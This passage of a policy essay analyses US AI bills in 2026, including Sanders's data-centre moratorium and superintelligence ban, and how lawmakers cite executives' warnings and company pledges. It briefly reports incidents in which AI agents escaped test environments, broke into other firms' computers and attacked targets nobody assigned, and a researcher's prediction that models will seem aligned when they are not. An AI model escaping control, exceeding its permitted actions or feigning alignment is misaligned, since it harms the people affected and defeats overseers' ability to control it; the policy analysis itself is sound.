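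| Musk | Interview, December 2025 | To slow down AI and robotics | Yes: "if he could" |
| Hassabis | Interview, January 2026 | A pause | Yes: if other countries and companies paused too |
| Amodei | Interview, February 2026 | An attempt to slow down | Yes: if other countries slowed down too |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Blog post, May 2023; Twitter post, March 2023 | Coordination and global regulation | He did not ask for a pause in either text |
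| Signatories of the pause letter | Open letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training models beyond GPT-4 | Mostly, but with a cut in the middle |
| Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others | *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Yes: until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |

The sponsors kept the conditions for a pause in the entries for Hassabis and Amodei but left them out of the heading. Someone who says in an interview that he would support a pause if everyone else paused has not called for a pause. Sanders's office described the bill as a "reasonable pause", but that phrase does not appear in any of the quotations in this finding.

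Amodei is an especially awkward person to cite in support of a pause. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which the sponsors quote in the first finding, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because others would carry on. The previous summer, he said on a podcast that he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down (Fortune, 2025). He could believe without contradiction that a joint slowdown would be good but is unlikely to happen, and the wording of his entry in the findings is compatible with that position.

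The entry on Altman presents two separate texts as one. The call for "some degree of coordination" comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a blog post he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The call for a global regulatory framework comes from a list of needs he posted on Twitter two months earlier.

The sponsors missed the best evidence in the blog post. In the sentence after the quoted passage, Altman and his co-authors suggest that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, which is much closer to a pause than anything the bill quotes. They also propose an international authority that could inspect the most powerful projects, and write that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" towards making it workable. The sponsors could have used that remark to connect superintelligence with data centres.

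The full post, however, does not argue for S. 4214. It said companies should be free to develop models below a high threshold without licences or audits, and that trying to stop superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Altman had also criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In May 2025 he told the Senate that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be disastrous. The bill, which requires prior approval, cites Altman from 2023 and gives the year, but omits his later testimony.

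Four months after Sanders introduced the bill, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international framework that could slow the technology. A finding written in August could have quoted Altman more fairly in support of a slowdown, but not in support of a construction ban in one country.

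Musk asked for more than the other executives did, but he had done the least to act on it. He signed the pause letter, but he also founded xAI in 2023. When he said he would slow AI down if he could, xAI was expanding its Memphis data centre, one of the world's largest for AI.

The strictest demands in this finding come from outside scientists. Hinton and Bengio wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. This comes close to putting the burden of proof on developers. The pause letter similarly demanded confidence before development, but the bill's sponsors replaced that sentence with an ellipsis. The omitted sentence explains better than any other in the letter why Sanders wanted the government to approve AI products before their release.

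### From superintelligence to buildings

Sanders said that he targeted data centres in order to slow AI's advance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). A warning about superintelligence supports a ban on buildings only if several further claims are true:

1. Developers need much more computing power to build the models that would be dangerous.
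2. They cannot get it without new or upgraded data centres in the United States, or in countries that the bill could influence.
3. A halt would therefore delay those models long enough to matter.
4. Congress would use the delay to pass suitable laws.
5. Those laws would reduce the danger.

The findings address none of these claims. Only the Zuckerberg entry mentions a data centre, and it gives the building's size and electricity use but not what Meta would train there. The sponsors use the word "superintelligence" in the findings but never in the operative provisions.

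The first claim is plausible, and both the EU and California already use computing power to decide which models need the strictest rules. The second is much weaker. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge calls the moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it would regulate buildings to limit computing power, and limit computing power to hold back capabilities. Existing data centres would keep running, and developers could devote more of that capacity to training or find more efficient methods. Purser also points out that when Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, companies kept building in nearby countries.

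The sponsors foresaw that construction might move abroad. A separate section of the bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those the sponsors want from Congress. Their summary, *Section by Section*, says those countries would need laws against "existential risks", a phrase that does not appear in the bill. Probably no country has all of these laws, so the ban would cover most of the world at first. Purser objects that it would use up America's lead in chips on labour and environmental demands unrelated to AI safety, and that long-lasting export controls encourage China to make its own chips.

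The halt would also affect many facilities that have little to do with advanced AI. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has either powerful server racks or a certain kind of liquid cooling. Purser notes that cloud and business data centres can meet the size and equipment test, and that AI accounted for only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025.

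The fourth claim depends on how Congress would respond. Under S. 4214, a single statute would be enough to end the moratorium, but only if it met every condition in the bill, from safety approval to union labour. Even a perfect system for approving AI models would not restart construction if data centres still raised electricity bills. The blog post *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill* misreads the bill as ending the moratorium once Congress passes any one of eight kinds of law, and defends it as a generous compromise on that basis.

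Congress could also ignore the conditions by repealing the statute, so S. 4214 could not force a future Congress to create an approval system. The bill could only make delay costly for companies that want to build data centers. Those companies might then lobby for an approval law they would otherwise resist, but they might equally lobby for repeal. A Congress willing to halt a major industry would probably be willing to require safety approval directly, which is the more natural response to the warnings about catastrophe.

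Even a law that met every condition might not address the danger Hinton and Bengio described. The government would approve products before release, but a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. The later Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which fits their statement much better.

The findings support the bill's conditions on workers fairly well, because six entries contain forecasts that machines will take over people's work. They hardly support the conditions on electricity, subsidies and the environment, though there was plenty of evidence to cite. Noor reported in the *Guardian* article *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that more than 200 advocacy groups had asked for a moratorium the previous December because of electricity bills and the climate. The AI Now Institute's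 *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports a halt to give states and local governments time to protect residents. These reasons for regulating data centers do not depend on what any executive thinks about superintelligence.

One reader who replied to Purser saw political value in combining these concerns, because people drawn to the moratorium by their electricity costs might start to take AI risk seriously. Purser worried that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause when it needed support from both parties.

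### The House version

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the companion bill on 24 June 2026 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats: André Carson, Steve Cohen, Jesús García, Dan Goldman, Adelita Grijalva, Jim McGovern, Terri Sewell, Rashida Tlaib and Bonnie Watson Coleman. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) repeats the Senate bill's findings and operative provisions, including the figures for the five fortunes, each given "as of the date of introduction of this Act". Those figures were almost certainly out of date, since the House bill came three months after the Senate's, and nobody seems to have rechecked the findings.

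Ocasio-Cortez presented the bill a little differently. In March, Sanders's office had written that the bill would stop products that threaten "the future of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by her office, refers to "long-term economic and social stability" in the same sentence of its summary. The text of her bill keeps Sanders's phrase. In both press releases she talked about surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, though she also spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society".

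### Opponents who ignored the quotations

Most opponents did not discuss what the executives had said. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China, according to the Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). The White House had published its own framework the week before, asking Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. It had also persuaded seven technology companies to pledge to pay for their data centres' power supply, which addresses complaints about electricity prices but not warnings about catastrophe.

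Opponents who worried about China could have cited the bill's second finding. Two of the executives it names, Hassabis and Amodei, had said that they would slow down only if others did, and had not endorsed a freeze by one country. Sanders would halt American construction whether or not others did the same. His export ban would put pressure on other countries, but China could continue with its own chips.

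Libertarian critics focused on costs and local control. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the bill a "declaration of war on computation". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said that tax revenue from data centres had helped a Virginia county cut its car tax, and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute objected that a national halt would take land-use decisions away from states and towns. Reason expected President Trump to veto the bill if it passed. The magazine accused Sanders of "unjustifiably" predicting that AI would do serious harm, without mentioning that he had taken many of those predictions from people who build AI or invest in it.

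Newspaper editorials also criticized the proposal. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Aren't the Enemy* (2026) called a nationwide moratorium "a historic mistake", and the *Washington Post* called it Sanders's "worst idea yet". According to Common Dreams, Sanders replied that Jeff Bezos owned the *Post* and was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics. Bezos's investments are a reason to read the editorial carefully, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

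### Opponents who answered them

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, addressed the quotations in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up* (2026). She noted that Sanders calls technology billionaires self-interested and untrustworthy but relies on "their words of warning" to justify the bill. She asked why the public should discount everything these billionaires say except when it helps his case.

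The usual answer, that people can distrust a salesman's praise and still believe his warnings, works for Musk's 2018 complaint that AI had no regulatory oversight. It doesn't work for Suleyman, whose forecast that AI will soon do most office work is also an advertisement for Microsoft's AI, or for Ellison, who was promoting surveillance. Omaar's objection is therefore much stronger against the first finding than against the second. She also argued that lawmakers who cared about AI safety would focus on model testing and transparency, but she did not mention that the bill calls for federal review before release.

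A *New York Times* guest essay similarly complained that quoting Musk, Gates and Ellison helped the industry spread its message. The blog post defending S. 4214 replies that this is a strange way to read a bill that lists the speakers' fortunes. In its view, Sanders wanted to show that even the people who stand to profit most from AI think the government should regulate it. Some of the entries in the second finding support this reading, but Farley, Gates and Ellison said nothing about regulation in the remarks the sponsors chose.

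The criticism from the left came from Marx (2026), who supported the moratorium. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, written for *The Nation*, Marx argued that Sanders had accepted the industry's exaggerated account of its products. In Marx's view, claims that AI will transform society or threaten humanity make chatbots seem more powerful than they are, and draw attention away from addiction, deepfakes and self-harm. If Marx is right, many of the bill's findings promote the industry's products. But Hinton and Bengio had no AI company to promote, so a commercial motive does not explain why they wanted superintelligence banned.

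Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill containing all the same quotations three weeks before Marx praised her for not falling for the industry's narratives the way Sanders had.

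## September to December 2026: new warnings, new bills and a backlash

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders had relied mostly on executives' predictions in the findings of Senate bill S. 4214, but this time he also relied on their companies' promises. Promises are more useful to a legislator than predictions because outsiders can check whether a company has kept them.

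### The promises to halt

The sponsors quoted three companies in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Meta had said it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The sponsors wrote that none of the companies had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words" and that their bill "holds these frontier labs to their words".

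The quotations come from safety policies that Anthropic published in 2023 and Meta and OpenAI published in 2025. Meta promised to stop work on a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. OpenAI would halt if a model reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its policy, until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. Anthropic would pause if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. The sponsors mentioned that the promises depended on safeguards, but not that each company judges its own safeguards.

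The sponsors also left out that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The omission hurt the sponsors' case, because if a company can cancel a pledge when its rivals catch up, there is a strong reason to put the pledge into law, as Bores had argued in New York.

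OpenAI gave them another argument they did not use. On 1 September it classified its new model, Astra, as its first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, as Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and presumably thought its safeguards met its own standard. If so, it kept its promise, but no public authority could check or overrule its judgement.

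The sponsors' claim that no company had taken meaningful steps was too sweeping. In August OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The companies chose when to stop and resume, and OpenAI was training again before the sponsors made their claim. The sponsors did not mention these pauses, though someone could fairly call them inadequate.

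The bill would also require more than the companies had promised. They had promised to halt temporarily until their safeguards were ready, and the proposed pause on advanced AI is similar, since it would last until a new regulator had written safety rules. But the bill would also ban superintelligence, which no company had promised never to build.

Sanders also said that the leaders of the major AI companies "publicly acknowledge" that the technology "is escaping their control". He was generalizing from specific incidents the companies had acknowledged that summer, in which their AI systems broke out of tests and into other firms' computers. Still, the incidents helped him answer the old suspicion, repeated in Axios's report on the bill, that talk of doom is advertising. A company may gain from saying that its future products could be dangerous, but it has much less to gain from admitting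 that a current one broke into another firm's computers.

### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade", which may be a longer period than Coxon meant. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, said that people who believe this keep working because of commercial incentives and the fear that less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology first, Common Dreams reported.

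The sponsors of the superintelligence ban quickly used these statements. Sanders wrote that even those who build AI admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", which is a fair summary. Casar called the situation an emergency and asked Congress to pass the ban, though he and Sanders had not yet published the bill's text.

Dozens of other members also called for action, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. They disagreed about what to do:

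- Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, promoted a bipartisan bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a committee of both parties to study it.
- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking.

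Coxon's warning could support any of these, because he gave a reason to worry and not a reason to prefer one law over another.

The most common objection to executives as witnesses is that they have a financial reason to exaggerate. Coxon had no obvious one, because he gave up his equity when he resigned. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, which was long enough to learn what his colleagues believed but did not make him an authority on whether they were right. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

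Republican leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as something to deal with in 2027 if they won.

### Executives ask for rules, and disagree about them

The day after Coxon's announcement, OpenAI asked Congress for a law setting mandatory national rules that depended on what a model can do. The rules would include testing, independent assessment, incident reports and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In May 2025 Altman had told Cruz that a heavy-handed prior approval process would be disastrous. His company was now asking for some kind of check before release, though this check would be much weaker than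 a licence if developers could decide for themselves whether their models had passed.

Cruz had changed too, and was negotiating a safety bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people close to the talks thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said that the three were working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". This was close to the danger Amodei had described to the Senate in 2023, but did not include the loss of control that Coxon and his colleagues feared.

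On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was an incident that summer in which a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

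Amodei's warning is more useful than the extinction statement because he described a mechanism, started from an event that outsiders had investigated, and gave a date by which people can see whether he was too pessimistic. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and speed limits among democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

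A lawmaker who quotes Amodei's essay in support of a pause has to leave out his statement that "pacing does not mean halting." Amodei also wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Three days later, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but he too wrote that pacing is not stopping.

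The two chief executives seemed to agree, but their companies disagreed about the Senate bill. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself. A senator could therefore quote both chief executives on the danger and still not know whether a particular bill addressed it.

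### From promises to scientists: the bill of 23 September

Sanders scheduled a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September and invited no company. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the speakers in advance: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents. In 2023 senators had learned about the danger largely from people who sold AI. Neither Hinton nor Cotra had an AI model to sell, and Cotra could tell senators what AI systems had already done.

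Sanders and Casar introduced their bill a week later. In their release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they named no executive and no longer quoted the companies' promises. Sanders cited "scientists" and Casar cited "experts", and they accused the companies of claiming to want to slow down while "racing ahead". Press reports on the bill do not mention any findings that quote an executive, as the findings in S. 4214 do.

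Sanders and Casar had also changed their definition of superintelligence. Their 3 September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A chatbot already on sale might arguably have met that test, and the ban would have been permanent. By 23 September the system had to *exceed* human performance across *most* domains. The ban would still cover any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, however it performed at other tasks.

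The bill has three main parts:

- It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".
- It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems.
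- It would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, work with allies, and export controls.

This would put the burden of proof on developers more directly than S. 4214, which left the approval system to a future Congress. The new bill would create the regulator itself. It also covers development, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for internal use. The bill would ban superintelligence no matter what a developer could prove, which makes it stricter than the statement Hinton and Bengio signed in 2025. That statement set conditions for lifting a ban.

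Two employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path and said he was not speaking for his employer, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). By contrast, sponsors of earlier bills had often cited people who had warned of the danger but never supported the proposed remedy.

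On the same day, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. They urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI and warned that it could outpace people's ability to control it, according to Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. Neither had asked for what Sanders was proposing in Washington. Sanders seemed to be answering Amodei's essay when he said that a driver racing towards a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal".

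### An OpenAI researcher, quoted to the Senate

On 30 September Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on AI in a subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had co-written the whistleblowers' letter on SB 1047. In his opening remarks (Kokotajlo 2026, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he twice quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher who was still working at OpenAI to make its models more capable.

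Selsam had written that researchers were growing dependent on AI models "even to perceive the world", and that he himself barely looked "at raw code anymore". He had also predicted that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", meaning that they would appear to share their developers' aims. The remark about code is much stronger evidence than the prediction because it describes his own work. A legislator can see why developers might miss a fault if they no longer read what their system writes, and can ask other companies whether their staff work the same way.

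Kokotajlo told the senators there was a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, though he said this was a guess. His two recommendations do not depend on that forecast. He wanted far more transparency, and complained that OpenAI had let outside investigators examine only one of several incidents and had given them six days on its premises. He also wanted companies to use less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10 per cent instead of the half or so he thought OpenAI and Anthropic used.

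He then said that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed to "pace the frontier" but "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". OpenAI had, however, suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month. Kokotajlo suggested a way to judge whether such steps count. If companies were really slowing down, the trend in their progress towards automated research would bend downwards. This is a better test than counting announcements, although the companies hold most of the data it would need.

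Ten other House members, from both parties, cited incidents rather than predictions that month when they asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. They pointed to cases in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Such incidents are closer to the evidence that Lofgren and Newsom had asked for when they opposed SB 1047. They show that developers can lose control of a system they are testing, though they do not prove that AI could end humanity.

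### "Not rein it in"

President Trump had already rejected the case for slowing down, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He also ordered the government to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake.

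Casar replied that experts were warning about superintelligence "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". Trump did say "We will only encourage superintelligence", but, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* pointed out, he apparently meant AI in general and did not know that the word has a narrower meaning. Sanders told reporters that he would rather be accused of alarmism than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel".

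On 5 October, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei and cited warnings from the company's own insiders. He said he did not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans for their savings while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". His evidence included Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's remark to CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed, and Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI would go "really, really badly" (Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*).

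Moreno conflated an employee's warning with an executive's estimate of a different outcome. Hubinger, the employee, spoke of everyone dying. Amodei's 25 per cent was for things going very badly, which could include disasters that most people survive. Sanders had used much the same statements to argue for a law, but Moreno said they showed that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc" on public debate. Moreno wanted the company to talk more about how AI could strengthen national security.

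Moreno's letter raised a reasonable question about why Amodei is raising money to build the technology faster if he believes there is a one-in-four chance of disaster. But the remedy was poor, because Moreno asked for a more reassuring tone without arguing that the estimate was wrong. American law requires a company that sells shares to tell investors about serious risks, and an executive who believed in the danger and kept quiet would be treating those investors worse than one who warned them.

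Amodei has answered this kind of criticism without naming Moreno. In September he wrote that Anthropic had asked for regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. In November he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. That view is reasonable, but it makes his own 25 per cent figure harder to interpret, and lawmakers who quote it should ask which choices he was assuming.

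The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November after the biggest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Talk of catastrophe may be good advertising, as critics had suspected since 2023, or investors may simply not have believed it.

### The draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted

Other critics thought Anthropic's leaders described the danger well but lobbied for too little. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In October Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a draft bill, written within the industry, that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed imminent catastrophic harm.

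Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said this was the only federal bill Anthropic had ever supported. In posts reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wrote that the company should be judged by its actions, and that its lobbying was consistent with wanting to race ahead "with as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible". He understood Anthropic's explanation to be that the bill was a mistake and the company's leaders had wanted something stronger, but he did not find that plausible.

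Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 partly support him, since the company had tried to limit how far the law could be enforced before harm occurred. But by 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory testing, and a rule that applies only when harm is imminent is a poor fit for his latest warning. If AI systems can improve faster than people can follow, a regulator may not recognise that harm is imminent until it is too late to prevent it.

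### Two essays on 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was "vastly beyond our understanding".

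| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Principles for a federal law | Standards shared among developers | A bill in Congress |
| What a developer must show | That it has assessed and tested the model, and that safeguards match the most capable models' abilities | That its safeguards are sufficient before it crosses each capability threshold | That an advanced system deserves federal approval |
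| Who can stop a model | A government authority | Unspecified | A new federal department |
| Superintelligence | No ban | Limits that rise as safety methods and human abilities improve | Permanent ban |

Amodei's proposal has five parts, set out in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the authorities could block it if it posed an unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The authorities could also stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards did not keep up with its abilities.

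This proposal lies between the state laws and the Sanders bill on the burden of proof. Authorities that block a model as too risky have to make the case against it, but the fifth rule shifts part of the burden to the developer, whose most capable models would have to meet a safety standard. Amodei also rejected two features of bills that the industry had favoured. Under his proposal, states could pass stricter rules than Congress, and a company that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

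He had Anthropic begin to follow the plan. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. (The Business Times' article opens by saying that he had delayed a model's release, which is different.) Anthropic would also try a waiting period of only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) noted. Earlier in November the company had released two new frontier models, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

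Amodei welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies had signed in September, but argued that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own conditional pledge to pause. In the new essay, Amodei again made a conditional promise, saying that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Lawmakers may well quote that promise, which has the same weakness as the ones Sanders quoted, because Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

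Altman and Brockman went further on superintelligence. They would rather never build it than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and they wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). This puts the burden of proof on developers almost as clearly as the pause letter did. But the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman now gave governments no specific role, although in 2023 he had wanted a government agency to enforce his proposal.

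The measure OpenAI suggests is also hard to use. The company wants to set thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A law based on perplexity would need someone independent to run the calculation.

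### How critics received them

Casar answered Amodei within hours: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." People who worry about catastrophe mostly found the proposal too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of Kokotajlo's research group argued that regulators cannot approve models one at a time because nobody knows how to determine what a model might do. They feared companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Amodei had given the Senate a similar warning in 2023.

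In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thought that Amodei had asserted his most important point, that careful companies can make the risks very small, without arguing for it. If Amodei is wrong about that, a 90-day waiting period only postpones the danger.

Conservative critics again accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in *National Review*, said the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion article on the conservative site Hot Air, expanded on the accusation Sacks had made in 2025. It claimed that the outside evaluators would come from a safety movement tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships, so the company would in effect supervise its competitors.

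That is a reason to regulate who can be an evaluator. Under Amodei's plan the government could do the testing itself or decide whom to license, and Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework already included conflict-of-interest rules. Anyone making the accusation also has to explain why Amodei had postponed his own next model. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

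Bullock praised the essay. To find out what Anthropic wants, he suggested that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and ask the company to support or oppose it in public.

### Congress after the midterm elections

That bill would go to a different Congress. Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November and take over in January 2027. In the outgoing Congress, AI legislation had "largely stalled", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The talks among Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, which OpenAI had hoped would succeed before Congress adjourned, had not produced a law by the end of November. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was unlikely to pass from the day Sanders introduced it. Like S. 4214 and every other bill that has not passed, it will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends, and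 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Amodei's proposals on China were the closest to becoming law. He supported three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and related technology, and negotiators were trying to add them to a defence bill that Congress had to pass before the end of the year. He argues that a larger lead over China would give American developers more time to be careful. The bills would not require developers to use the time for that, and a company could use it to build faster.

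In January, Democrats will take control of the Senate's agenda from Cruz and Thune. House Democrats may create the special committee on AI that Gallego proposed, though their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to do so as of September. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.
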